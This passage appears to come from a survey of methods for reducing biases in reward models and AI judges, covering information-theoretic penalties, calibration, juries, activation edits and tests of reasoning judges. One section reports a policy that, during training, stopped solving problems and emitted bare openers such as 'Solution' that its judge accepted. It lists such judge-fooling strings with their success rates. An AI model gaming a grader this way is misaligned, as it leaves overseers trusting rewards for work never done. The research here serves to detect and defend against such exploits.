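Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, propose a similar method called DIR, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. It maximizes

I(preference; prompt and responses) − λ × I(preference; feature),

where "preference" is the reward model's prediction of which response wins. The prediction should depend on the text as a whole but reveal nothing about the feature. Mutual information, I, measures how much one variable reveals about another:

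I(X; Y) = average of log[ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

Mutual information is zero only if X and Y are independent, whereas a correlation can be zero even when they are dependent, because it measures only how well a straight line fits. Suppose answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens are equally common and score 0, 1 and 0. The correlation between length and score is zero, so a correlation penalty such as ODIN's would correct nothing. But length determines the score, and the mutual information is 0.92 bits, the maximum possible for these scores.

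Mutual information is hard to calculate for long texts, so DIR uses estimates. Minimizing the ordinary preference loss takes care of the first term. For the second, a small classifier tries to guess the feature b from the difference H between the reward model's internal states for the two responses. The penalty is

average over pairs i of { log q(bᵢ | Hᵢ) − average over j of log q(bⱼ | Hᵢ) },

where q is the classifier's predicted probability and j runs over all the pairs in the batch. Suppose the preferred answer is longer in half the pairs. If the classifier always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 1.10. If it can only guess, with a probability of 0.5, the penalty is zero. The reward model and the classifier train in alternation. A classifier that is too weak to find the feature would make the reward model look unbiased.

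For length, however, b records only which response is longer. Suppose a reward model judges answers solely by how close they are to 200 tokens. It prefers 200 tokens to both 100 and 300, so if the two comparisons are equally common, the longer answer wins half the time and the model's preference is independent of b. DIR could therefore miss this bias, even though mutual information can detect this kind of non-linear dependence.

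In a test on formatting, DIR removed about as much bias as Zhang and colleagues' correlation penalty and was more accurate on most of RewardBench. Li and colleagues planted a preference for bold text and lists in the training data, as Zhang and colleagues had done. The ordinary reward model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, chose bold versions 89.0% of the time and list versions 92.5%. DIR reduced these shares to 51.2% and 52.0%, and the correlation penalty reduced them to 50.5% and 53.0%. DIR was 2.5 to 7.3 points more accurate than the correlation penalty on three of the four parts of RewardBench and 4 points less accurate on the fourth. Compared with the ordinary reward model, it gained between 6 and 9 points on the same three parts and lost 5 on the fourth.

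The researchers tested only the length correction by training policies. PPO training raised Llama-3.1-8B's average over nine benchmarks from 62.8% to 66.2% with DIR and to 63.3% with a public Skywork reward model. One trivia benchmark accounts for about three quarters of DIR's gain. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, the DIR policy won 19.7% of comparisons and the Skywork policy won 13.2%, which is better evidence that the correction helped.

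Correcting two biases together weakened each correction. Li and colleagues also planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in the training data, then tested the reward models on pairs with the phrase in the rejected response. Accuracy was 82.6% for an ordinary reward model, 88.6% when DIR targeted only this phrase, and 84.4% when it also targeted length. Correcting both biases still gave the best overall accuracy on RM-Bench, at 70.0%, compared with 68.4% for correcting length alone and 67.3% for ordinary training.

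### What "causal" can mean

The papers on RRM, Crome and Wang and colleagues' method all use the word "causal", but it can refer to two different claims. One is about people, such as the claim that accuracy causes readers to prefer an answer while length does not. The researchers assume such claims rather than test them. In Crome, a language model chooses the causal attributes, and Wang and colleagues explain in a footnote that by "true" causality they mean "the user's belief about what is true."

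The other claim is about the reward model: its score would not change if a surface feature changed and everything relevant to quality stayed the same. Edited responses can test or teach this, but only under certain conditions:

- The edit has to change the intended attribute.
- It must not change anything else that affects quality.
- The editor's own style must not reveal which response should win.

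Crome partly meets the last condition because Gemini writes both the improved responses, which are labeled as preferred, and the worsened ones, which are labeled as rejected. In the pairs that He and colleagues add, the edited response is always the rejected one, so the reward model could learn to penalize the editor's style.

When an edit meant to change only a superficial feature also changes quality, training on it can create a new bias. Suppose a reward model correctly gives length no credit, and an editor lengthens an answer but also adds an explanation worth half a point. If the two versions are labeled a tie, the reward model can fit that label by deducting half a point for length. It will then underrate long answers whose extra length added no quality. Conversely, an edit meant to improve quality can teach the reward model to reward whatever else the editor changed.

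Crome's theoretical guarantee also assumes that changes in quality do not change surface features. This often fails for length. Adding a missing step to a proof, for example, makes it both better and longer, and Srivastava and colleagues mention that length may change with clarity. Their neutral pairs address the problem in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover cases where quality affects length.

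Wang and colleagues avoid edits, but they acknowledge that independence is a weaker property than counterfactual invariance. Suppose a reward model adds a point for length on technical questions and deducts a point for it on casual questions. If both kinds of question are equally common, long and short answers can have the same distribution of scores, even though changing the length of any answer would change its score.

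If long answers tend to be more accurate, even an unbiased reward model will score them higher on average and fail the independence test. The penalty would then push the model to underrate long answers, just as forcing the correlation with length to zero can. The conditional version reduces this problem by comparing responses that raters treated alike, but it relies on the raters' choices, which may also be biased toward length.

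### The information that debiasing removes

A feature can be irrelevant to quality and still help predict it. If a reward model cannot check a difficult answer, and the longer answer is right 60% of the time, ignoring length reduces its accuracy from 60% to 50%. Wang and colleagues found a similar loss in experiments with film reviews, using training data in which every positive review mentioned a concept such as comedy. The conditional penalty reduced the resulting bias from 20.1 to 8.0, but accuracy on reviews that mentioned comedy fell from 75.8% to 56.4%. The unconditional penalty reduced the bias only to 12.4 but raised accuracy to 89.5%, so removing more of the bias did not always give a better classifier.

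RM-Bench shows this trade-off. The wrong answer has the more elaborate style in its Hard comparisons, and the correct answer does in its Easy comparisons. A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on both.

| Reward model | Hard | Normal | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 41.3% | 74.4% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 50.0% | 78.2% | 91.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DIR with λ = 1 | 47.9% | 73.6% | 88.9% |
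| Llama-3.1-8B, DIR with λ = 10 | 64.4% | 71.3% | 74.9% |

DynaCF improved the Hard result with almost no loss on the Easy one, but the gap between them was still 41 points, so style still decided many comparisons. The stronger DIR penalty narrowed the gap from 41 points to about 10, while the average over the three levels stayed at about 70%.

Li and colleagues consider the lower Easy score a sign of overcorrection. But some of the Easy accuracy came from a preference for style, which a policy trained on the scores could exploit by making its wrong answers more elaborate. The researchers chose λ = 1 for their main experiments because it gave the highest accuracy on RewardBench, where the stronger penalty caused a large drop. If the better answers in a benchmark tend to have the favored style, choosing λ by accuracy will keep some of the bias.

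## Correcting scores after training

Retraining a scorer is not always possible. A company that pays for a commercial judge has no access to its weights, and one that downloads a reward model may not have the preference data used to train it. Both can still correct the scores. Users of an AI judge can change how they ask for a verdict or adjust the verdict afterwards, and users of an open reward model can also alter the network's activations while it scores a response.

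### Swapping the order and adding a reference

To correct for answer order, developers ask the judge twice and average. If f(A, B) is the judge's confidence that the first answer shown is better, the corrected confidence in A is

½ × [ f(A, B) + 1 − f(B, A) ].

Suppose the judge gives A 70% when A comes first and gives B 60% when B comes first, which leaves A 40%. The corrected confidence in A is the average, ½ × (0.70 + 0.40) = 0.55. Coming first raised either answer's score by 15 percentage points, and averaging cancels this effect.

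Swapping the order of the answers doubles the number of calls to the judge and corrects only for order bias. It doesn't correct for other biases, such as a preference for long answers. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) tested swapping on five preference datasets with Muse-Glimmer-30B, a recent open model from Meta, as the judge. Swapping improved the judge's agreement with the human labels by at most about two percentage points.

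A reference answer helps when the judge cannot answer the question itself. For example, a judge that cannot solve a math problem may still identify which of two answers matches a given solution. Someone has to write and check the references, which is only practical for questions with a fairly definite answer. A reference also does little when both answers match it, because the judge must then choose based on something else, such as style.

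### Calibration against human labels

If developers have some comparisons with human labels, they can adjust the judge's confidence to fit them. Platt scaling, a standard method, replaces the confidence f with

σ( a × log[f/(1 − f)] + b )

and chooses a and b to make the human choices as probable as possible. With only two numbers to fit, a few hundred labels may be enough.

A judge can be well calibrated overall and still have a length bias. Suppose it assigns 80% confidence to its choice in each of 100 comparisons. In 50 of them it favors the longer answer, and people agree 65% of the time. In the other 50 it favors the shorter answer, and people agree 95% of the time. The average agreement is 80%, so Platt scaling has nothing to correct, yet the judge's confidence is 15 points too high when it favors the longer answer and 15 points too low when it favors the shorter one.

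CaLLM, the method that *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* introduces, looks for errors within such groups. It defines the bias for a group g as

max over I of | average of (Y − f) in group g, for f in I |,

where Y is 1 if people preferred the first answer and 0 otherwise, and I is a band of confidence, such as 70 to 80%. Calibrating many groups at once is known as multicalibration.

Developers don't have to list the groups. CaLLM converts the two answers into vectors, subtracts one from the other, and compresses the difference into 4 to 32 numbers. An algorithm called MCGrad then uses these numbers and the judge's confidence to find regions where the confidence is too high or too low, and corrects it there. The table shows how often the judge agreed with the human labels. In each test, the researchers used four fifths of the data for calibration and the rest for evaluation.

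| Dataset | Labeled pairs | Uncorrected | Platt scaling | CaLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU (safety-related prompts) | 73,900 | 63% | 64% | 69% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 53,800 | 63% | 65% | 68% |
| PPE (votes in many languages) | 10,200 | 64% | 65% | 67% |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 86% | 88% | 93% |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 79% | 80% | 81% |

CaLLM also reduced the worst calibration error by a median of 64% for groups defined by answer order, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The four other corrections tested, including swapping, achieved reductions of at most 36%, 22% and 31%, respectively. Adding information about which answer was longer to CaLLM cut the remaining length error by about a third on average, so specifying a known bias is worthwhile.

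CaLLM's higher accuracy may come from learning what the raters in each dataset like rather than from removing bias. It uses a summary of both answers together with thousands of human choices, so it could partly work as a small reward model. It also treats the human labels as correct, so a judge calibrated on arena votes should favor lists about as much as arena voters do. If those voters believe confident errors, calibration preserves that tendency too.

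CaLLM needs only one call per comparison, plus the vectors. A small separate model can supply the vectors, so the method works with commercial judges. The labels are the main expense. On MT-Bench, with fewer than 600 labels for calibration, the gain was small. CaLLM handles only choices between two answers, not single scores.

### Juries of several models

A jury takes a majority vote among several judges. Verga and colleagues proposed one in 2024, called PoLL, with models from different families. If three judges each err with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

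3p²(1 − p) + p³.

If three judges each err on 20% of comparisons and their errors are independent, the majority errs on 10.4% (9.6% where exactly two judges are wrong plus 0.8% where all three are), about half the error rate of a single judge. If the judges always err on the same comparisons, the majority still errs on 20%, and the two extra judges add expense without reducing errors. If the three judges are right or wrong together on half of all comparisons and err independently on the rest, the majority errs on 15.2%, so the jury gives half the improvement that fully independent judges would.

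There is little direct evidence on how strongly judges' errors correlate. Fu and Liu tested three open models as judges across languages, and the models' majority vote beat the best single model in only two of ten tests. The judges may have shared many errors, but the same result could also occur with independent errors if one judge were much more accurate than the others. For example, if three judges have independent error rates of 10%, 30% and 30%, their majority vote is wrong 13.2% of the time, more often than the best judge alone.

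*Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compared how similarly nine models respond to five test prompts. Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's GPT models were about as similar to each other as models within one family. This suggests that choosing judges from different companies does not guarantee independence, although five prompts are a small sample and models that respond similarly do not necessarily make the same errors.

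Juries help most with biases that differ between judges. In Awuni and colleagues' tests, the Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 7.6 points more than the other judges did. Averaging its scores with those of two judges from other families shrinks that advantage to about 2.5 points.

A majority vote among AI judges corrects an error only when most of the judges avoid it, and it can amplify a bias they all share. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three AI judges, each of which chose the sycophantic version of an answer in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. If each judge chooses it 80% of the time, independently of the others, the majority chooses it 89.6% of the time.

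### A second model as auditor

In a vote, the judges don't see each other's reasoning. Wang and colleagues had one model write out its reasoning and answer, then gave both to a second model, the auditor, which made the final decision. The auditor's prompt did not mention bias.

In the main tests, the first model was Qwen2.5-72B and the auditor came from a different model family. The researchers added one of four misleading cues to exam questions: a claimed majority, an expert endorsement, an irrelevant remark, or the user's own opinion. Each figure in the table is the accuracy on 200 questions.

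| Setup | Majority | Experts | Irrelevant remark | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, no auditor | 83.0% | 66.5% | 95.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o as auditor | 88.7% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 64.0% |
| GLM-5 as auditor | 57.5% | 71.5% | 93.0% | 89.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 as auditor | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 alone | 87.5% | 82.0% | 97.0% | 88.0% |

The best auditor depended on the bias. GPT-4o improved the results most for claimed majorities and expert endorsements but did not help with the user's opinion, where GLM-5 did best. Kimi-K2.5 resisted the cues well when it answered alone but was a poor auditor. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a difference between resisting a bias and correcting another model's biased reasoning, which they consider separate abilities. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kimi scored 40% as an auditor on the first cue, while always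 accepting Qwen's answer would have scored 83%. Kimi must have replaced many correct answers with wrong ones, or given its decisions in a form that the researchers' scoring did not recognize.

The researchers then chose an auditor for each cue using half of the questions and tested it on the other half. Average accuracy was 88.4%, compared with 82.4% when GPT-4o audited everything and 80.5% without an audit. All of the advantage over GPT-4o came from using GLM-5 when the user stated an opinion.

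However, Kimi-K2.5 alone averaged 88.6% on the full set of questions, and GLM-5 alone resisted users' opinions about as well as it did when auditing Qwen (88.5% versus 89.0%). A developer who can change judges would therefore gain about as much by replacing Qwen, without paying for two models. Auditing makes more sense when the developer has to keep the first judge, for example because they have fine-tuned it for their own use. Even then, auditing roughly doubles the response time, and the developer has to know which bias to expect.

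The method was less successful on pairs of answers with human preference labels. When the user expressed an opinion, Qwen agreed with the labels 25.5% of the time. Adding GPT-4o as an auditor raised this to 53.0%, barely above guessing, and GPT-4o scored 58.5% when it judged the pairs alone. The tests covered only cues planted in the prompt, so they don't show whether an auditor would correct a preference for length or formatting.

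### Removing a direction from a reward model

A reward model turns its final internal state, a long vector h, into a score. Fein and colleagues correct the score by removing the part of h that represents an unwanted feature. They start with pairs of inputs that differ in the feature, such as a hedged and an unhedged version of the same answer. The average difference between their internal states, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. The corrected state is

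h′ = h − α(p · h)p,

where α sets the strength and is normally 1. If h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4): the first component is gone and the second is unchanged. To correct several biases together, the researchers first make their directions perpendicular and then subtract each component.

Many reward models compute the score as a weighted sum, r = w · h. For these models, the correction changes the score by −α(p · h)(w · p), which is large only if the response shows the feature strongly and the weights raise or lower the score for it. Replacing w once with w − α(w · p)p gives the same result, so the correction takes almost no extra computation. It needs no human preference labels, but it needs suitable pairs for every bias, typically about 500 examples per dataset.

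Fein and colleagues tested three reward models from Skywork, one from AllenAI and the older DeBERTa model. To test for length bias, they had Llama-3.1-8B solve each of a set of school math problems many times and kept one correct and one wrong solution per problem. The same model then expanded the correct solutions from an average of 171 words to 477. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct solution, short or long, to the wrong one. Without a length bias, the short and long versions should win equally often.

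| Reward model | Short version | Short, corrected | Long version | Long, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones on these problems, and its 83.7% came entirely from favoring longer solutions. The newer models favored shorter ones. The correction reduced the gap in every case, from 25 points to about 6 for AllenAI's model but only slightly for Skywork-Llama-8B. Part of the original gap may have been justified if Llama introduced mistakes when it expanded the solutions.

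The same method works well on hedging. Before the correction, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. After the correction, the effect was between −3.6 and 1.8 points. Reward models usually preferred a hedged wrong answer to a direct wrong one in 14 of 20 tests, up from one before the correction.

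After the correction, the reward models still scored the direct version of the correct answer higher in 55 to 77% of cases on questions they judged correctly, but they scored the hedged version higher in 18 of 20 tests on questions they judged wrongly. The penalty on hedges had evidently been hiding some information about which questions the models could judge.

For labels of low, medium or high confidence, the full-strength correction raised the correlation between Skywork-Qwen-8B's preferred label and its correctness from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered Skywork-Llama-8B's from 0.35 to 0.13. At half strength, Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation stayed at 0.35. Developers would have to tune the correction's strength, α, for each model.

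### Answer options and general accuracy

A classifier reward model scores one response at a time, but the order of options in the user's question can still affect its accuracy. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option between positions A and D and measured the standard deviation of accuracy, which ranged from 0.8 points for Skywork-Llama-8B on MMLU to 27.7 for DeBERTa on math. DeBERTa strongly favored the last option, while the other models tended to favor the first over the last. The correction cut DeBERTa's standard deviation on math to 4.3. It usually made little difference for the newer models. For example, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's standard deviation on math fell only from 17.2 to 16.0.

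Correcting length, order and hedging together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers' statistical test rules out a loss of 5 points or more. This is a loose standard, because about 5 points separate the first and fifth models on that leaderboard.

In best-of-n sampling, the length correction made scores almost unrelated to length across 64 answers to the same math question, and did so better than local regression. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but only because DeBERTa gained 3.6 points. The other four models changed by 0.2 points or less. On everyday requests, the correction raised the length-controlled win rate for four models and lowered it for AllenAI's.

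### Why agreement and model style resist the correction

Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favor answers that agree with the user. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence such as "I think the answer is X." When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models switched to it in 24 to 63% of cases. When the user suggested the right answer, the models chose it in 60 to almost 100% of cases, down from 100% without the suggestion.

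Removing the direction for agreement often reduced the first problem, but it also made the reward models ignore useful suggestions. On math questions that AllenAI's model got wrong by itself, the rate at which it accepted correct suggestions fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. It also accepted wrong suggestions more often than before.

The reason is that the internal state represents agreement with a correct user in much the same way as agreement with a mistaken one. The researchers trained a simple linear classifier to tell the two apart, and its AUC was between 0.49 and 0.77 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for telling long answers from short ones. Agreement is bad when the user is wrong, and a fixed direction applied to every question cannot take that into account.

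For model style, they measured how typical a response is of one language model compared with others. Its typicality for model m is

(log-probability per byte under m) − (median of the same quantity under the other models).

They calculated this for ten language models and 4,800 responses and compared it with the rewards. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but some were larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Two of the five are based on Llama, so familiarity with the base model can't be the main explanation. Some of the higher scores may be justified, because text typical of a stronger model may be better, and the test did not hold quality constant.

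Fein and colleagues classify style as resistant to the method because a linear classifier detected it only moderately well (AUC 0.66 to 0.85). They did not report rewards after removing a style direction. For two reward models, the classifier detected answer position no better than style, yet they count position as correctable. The evidence that agreement resists the method is therefore much stronger than the evidence that style does.

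### Fixing the activity of individual neurons

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, make a similar correction inside the network. Their method, CIRM, targets length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the prompt. For each feature, it finds the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with the amount of the feature in 500 RewardBench examples. When the reward model scores a new response, CIRM sets these neurons to their median values:

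r = r(x, m*),

where x is the prompt and response and m* is the set of fixed values. Two responses then can't differ in score through those neurons, most of which are in the network's early layers. The method changes fewer than 2% of all neurons and needs no retraining, but the developer has to search for the best number of neurons for each feature.

CIRM avoids the trade-off that length corrections often cause, partly because it changes so little. On RewardBench pairs in which the shorter answer was better, it raised FsfairX's accuracy only from 77.9% to 78.0%, while a simple length penalty raised it to 85.1%. On the Hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, CIRM raised the accuracy of GRM, a 2-billion-parameter model, from 45.7% to 47.6% but lowered FsfairX's from 49.8% to 49.0%. CIRM changed about 21,000 neurons in GRM and only 1,900 in the larger FsfairX.

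The effect on trained policies was clearer. Shinoda and colleagues used the reward models to label answers to 60,000 prompts, then trained Llama-3-8B on those labels with DPO.

| Reward model | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | Uncorrected win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 37.5% | 47.5% | 2,193 |
| GRM with length penalty | 44.5% | 40.2% | 1,571 |
| GRM with CIRM | 41.9% | 50.1% | 2,201 |
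| FsfairX | 37.8% | 49.7% | 2,368 |
| FsfairX with length penalty | 44.0% | 46.9% | 1,881 |
| FsfairX with CIRM | 39.5% | 51.2% | 2,345 |

CIRM improved both measures of quality with both reward models, and the answers stayed about as long as before. The length penalty did better on the length-controlled measure and worse on the uncorrected win rate. With Gemma-2-9B as the policy, CIRM again improved both measures when FsfairX supplied the labels, but when GRM supplied them, the uncorrected win rate fell slightly, from 57.2% to 56.6%.

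## How biases differ between types of judge

A developer who cannot correct a scorer may be able to replace it with another type, such as a reasoning judge built on a model like OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek-R1. Tests only partly support the expectation that such a judge, because it works through the problem, will rely less on length, tone or a claimed majority. They also show that text that merely looks like reasoning can mislead a judge.

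### Reasoning judges and misleading cues

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models with similar models that do not reason before answering. The pairs were DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and R1-70B, a Llama model trained to reason, and Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o was a fifth judge. In one test, the prompt included a claim that most people favored the wrong answer, and in another, a claim that an expert did. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each judge lost, averaged over four datasets.

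| Judge | Reasons first | Claimed majority, preference pairs | Claimed expert, factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 32.5 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 20.5 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 36.5 | 13.8 |
| R1-70B | yes | 27.8 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o | no | 7.3 | 6.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning does not make judges more resistant to a claimed majority on preference pairs. Their averages suggest that it helps somewhat, since each reasoning model lost less accuracy than its non-reasoning counterpart. But GPT-4o lost far less than either reasoning model, so the choice of model mattered more than whether it reasoned. When the cue was a claimed expert's opinion, reasoning helped in one pair of models and hurt in the other. In the reasoning the researchers examined, the models started with their own assessment and then moved toward the majority's answer, so a judge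 can use its reasoning to justify following a cue.

DeepSeek-R1 was also 11 points more accurate when the better answer came second. The researchers suggest that reasoning models treat the first answer as a draft and the second as the conclusion. Inserting "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the answers increased the preference for the second one, an effect they call superficial reflection bias. However, DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before judging, had a larger gap of 34.5 points, so the preference may come from training data that the DeepSeek models share.

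One of their remedies seems to have overcorrected. On one preference dataset, adding a claim that a majority preferred one answer, always the worse one, reduced the five judges' average accuracy to 47%. Adding five worked examples in which the right verdict goes against such a claim raised the average to 74%, and every judge then did better than it had with no claim at all. A judge could have improved this way by rejecting whichever answer the majority supposedly preferred.

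Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested the opposite of a reasoning judge. A typed decision model returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text at all. The researchers gave eight of these models and seven ordinary AI judges the same prompts, most of them from Ye and colleagues, and calculated

excess = share of verdicts unchanged on repetition − share unchanged after the cue.

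This removes the reversals that happen by chance. Lukassen and colleagues speak of a bias only when the excess is clearly above 5 points.

Each typed decision model was biased in three to eight of the twelve tests. All eight models changed verdicts when the answers swapped places, while the five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly did. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical typed model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The ordinary judges write a short explanation before the verdict, so these results fit the idea that reasoning helps. They don't prove it, because the two groups also differ in size and training, and the same prompts tended to mislead both. The typed models repeat their verdicts more reliably and cost 37 times less than the 2026 judges.

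### Openers that judges accept as answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) tested judges on responses that contained no answer. Each judge saw a question, a correct reference answer and a response, and had to decide whether the response matched the reference. The weakness first appeared during training, when a policy stopped solving problems and wrote only short opening phrases, and its judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting them.

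The researchers then tried ten such responses on five datasets. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and the other six were words or phrases such as "Thought process:" and "Solution" in four languages. The table shows how often each judge accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as a correct answer to school math (GSM8K) and competition math (MATH) problems, followed by the average acceptance rate over all ten responses and five datasets.

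| Judge | Step-by-step opener, GSM8K | Step-by-step opener, MATH | Average, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 86.6% | 70.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.8% | 86.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 53.6% | 42.6% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.2% | 27.0% | 12.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.4% | 44.5% | 12.4% |
| o1 | 37.3% | 15.2% | 6.0% |
| Multi-sub RM (trained judge) | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Master-RM-7B (trained judge) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

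The reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o on average but accepted the opener on more than a third of the school math problems. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 57.7% of the MATH problems. An ordinary test would not have revealed the flaw, since Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human verdicts on real responses about as well as GPT-4o did (kappa of 0.88 and 0.90).

Telling a judge to reason first did not reliably fix the problem. With reasoning and a majority vote over five attempts, Qwen2.5-72B's average fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. One possible explanation is that the judge solves the problem itself and then compares its own solution, instead of the response, with the reference. Removing the question from the prompt makes that harder, and doing so cut Qwen2.5-72B's average from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. But on a set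 of general questions, the average fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Training on negative examples worked better. Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 graded responses that another group had used to train Multi-sub RM. They sampled 20,000 of the questions and had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution and labeled it wrong. A typical example is a sentence saying that one needs to find the sets A and B and then their intersection. None of the ten test responses appeared among these examples. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined data to produce Master-RM-7B.

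Most of the improvement came from the original data, which had already reduced the average acceptance rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The negative examples mainly lowered the rates that were still high. On general questions, Multi-sub RM still accepted "Thought process:" 10.9% of the time, compared with 2.0% for Master-RM-7B. On real responses, the two judges' agreement with people was about the same.

A wrong answer with a full, fluent explanation is harder to filter out than a response that consists only of an opener. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) studies judges that see the reasoning behind an answer. Weak judges often accepted wrong answers when the reasoning was fluent. Strong judges partly used the reasoning as evidence, but reasoning that seemed good misled them too. Both the fluency and the factual accuracy of the reasoning affected the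 verdicts.

### Reward models and judges on the same test

Comparing classifier reward models with AI judges requires a test that works on both, and *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* provides one for most of its 12 biases. The researchers took 500 human-labeled preference pairs per bias. For biases toward a feature of the text, they used Gemini 2.0 Flash to add the feature to the worse answer and remove it from the better one. For biases involving a claimed majority or a reflective phrase, they changed the judge's prompt and left the answers alone. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to recheck the rewritten pairs and discarded those in which the better answer no longer seemed better. Two doctoral students reviewed a sample of 100 rewritten pairs and found that the original preference still held in 97.

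The measure is

reversal rate = correct verdicts that become wrong / all verdicts that were correct before the change.

The table gives the lowest and highest reversal rates for seven classifier reward models, three prompted judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qwen2.5-7B and Kimi-K2) and three models the researchers count as reasoning judges (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini). An empty cell means there is no comparable test.

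| Feature | Classifier reward models | Prompted judges | Reasoning judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12.5–38.2% | 13.0–66.0% | 11.2–30.5% |
| Format | 20.4–50.2% | 12.2–42.2% | 13.7–22.1% |
| Certainty (assertive tone) | 6.3–28.1% | 9.0–35.3% | 5.9–11.6% |
| Order | | 25.4–52.8% | 7.9–9.6% |
| Self-preference | | | |
| Apparent rigor: citations | 3.5–12.4% | 5.8–28.2% | 3.1–10.6% |
| Apparent rigor: figures and technical terms | 7.8–38.2% | 1.4–45.5% | 1.7–10.0% |

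The reasoning judges look best, and the researchers conclude that reasoning reduces bias. But the high figures for prompted judges come from GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Qwen model, and Kimi-K2, another prompted judge, is much stronger. Across the nine biases that apply to every type of judge, the average reversal rate, weighted by the number of pairs, was 9.1% for Kimi-K2. For the reasoning judges, it was 8.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 12.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and 14.1% for o4-mini. The two newest Skywork reward models each had 11.4%, lower than two of the three reasoning judges, and the other five reward models had between 20.6% and 26.6%. The rates differed more within each type than between the best models of each type. The reasoning judges' clearest advantage is on order bias.

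Small models trained specifically as judges did worst. Prometheus-7B reversed 62.5% of its correct verdicts when the wrong answer contained a citation, and 68.6% when it contained precise figures or technical terms. The second test comes closest to testing the effect of formal notation. One example from the benchmark includes the false but exact-sounding claim that 0.110 is "0.20 greater" than 0.90.

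The reflective phrase Wang and colleagues discovered does not seem to affect reasoning judges more than others. When the better answer came first, followed by the phrase, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reversed 11.4% of its correct verdicts, compared with 8.7% for Kimi-K2 and 33.7% for Qwen2.5-7B.

The reversal rate also includes changes that the bias did not cause. Across all its tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones, but changed 291 wrong verdicts to correct ones. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the figures were 1,087 and 118, so its reversals are much better evidence of bias.

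The finding that reward models are especially sensitive to gender and race has a similar problem. The researchers put a sentence such as "I am a woman." in front of the better answer, and reward models reversed 15 to 35% of their correct verdicts for gender and 18 to 55% for race. Any such opening is odd in a chatbot's answer, and the benchmark has no neutral opening for comparison, so some of the reversals may be due to the oddness rather than to gender or race. Lukassen and colleagues included a neutral opening in their own tests, a note that the author is a software engineer.

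### Why comparisons between studies are difficult

Many tests of AI judges don't apply to a classifier reward model. Lukassen and colleagues left reward models out because five of the nine biases they tested involve the order of the answers or refer to an answer by its label, and a reward model usually scores one answer at a time. Self-preference is also hard to compare between the two, because a classifier reward model writes no answers of its own. Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning reduces self-preference in AI judges.

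Results for the same judge can also differ greatly between datasets. When DeepSeek-R1 was told that a majority preferred one of the answers, its accuracy fell by 36 points on one of Wang and colleagues' preference datasets and by 13 on another.

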